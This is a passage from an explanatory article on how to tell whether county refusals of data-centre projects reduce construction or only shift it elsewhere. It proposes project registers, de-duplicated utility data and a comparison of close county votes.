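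This balance could change as equipment makers expand. Hitachi Energy, for example, expects to open a new transformer plant in Virginia in 2028. If equipment and power become easier to get while more counties refuse projects, permission could become the main limit on construction. Companies might then build less in total, or pay communities much more to accept data centres.

### How to follow a refused project

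Trackers currently follow places rather than companies, so they may not show when a company moves a project. A useful register would give each project a permanent number and record its owner, eventual user, size and every site the company considered. Companies would object to publishing rejected sites while they were still negotiating, but a state could release the records after two or three years. Researchers could then see whether 500 MW of refused capacity had opened elsewhere.

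Utilities already have some of the data needed to tell whether restrictions reduce building or move it. A company that asks three utilities for the same 500 MW often has to identify itself to each, so regulators could compare the requests in confidence and publish a total without duplicates. Equipment makers could also report how many cancelled orders they resold to American sites and how many went abroad.

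Close votes would provide the best comparison. A county board that approves a project by one vote is probably much like one that rejects a similar project by one vote. Researchers could compare the data-centre capacity that opens within 100 miles of each county, and the total capacity of the companies involved. If capacity near the refusing county catches up with capacity near the approving one, the project moved nearby. If only the company's total catches up, the project moved farther away. If neither does, the refusal reduced building. For most of the 2026 votes, the result will not be clear until about 2030, when the refused data centres would have been open for a year or two.
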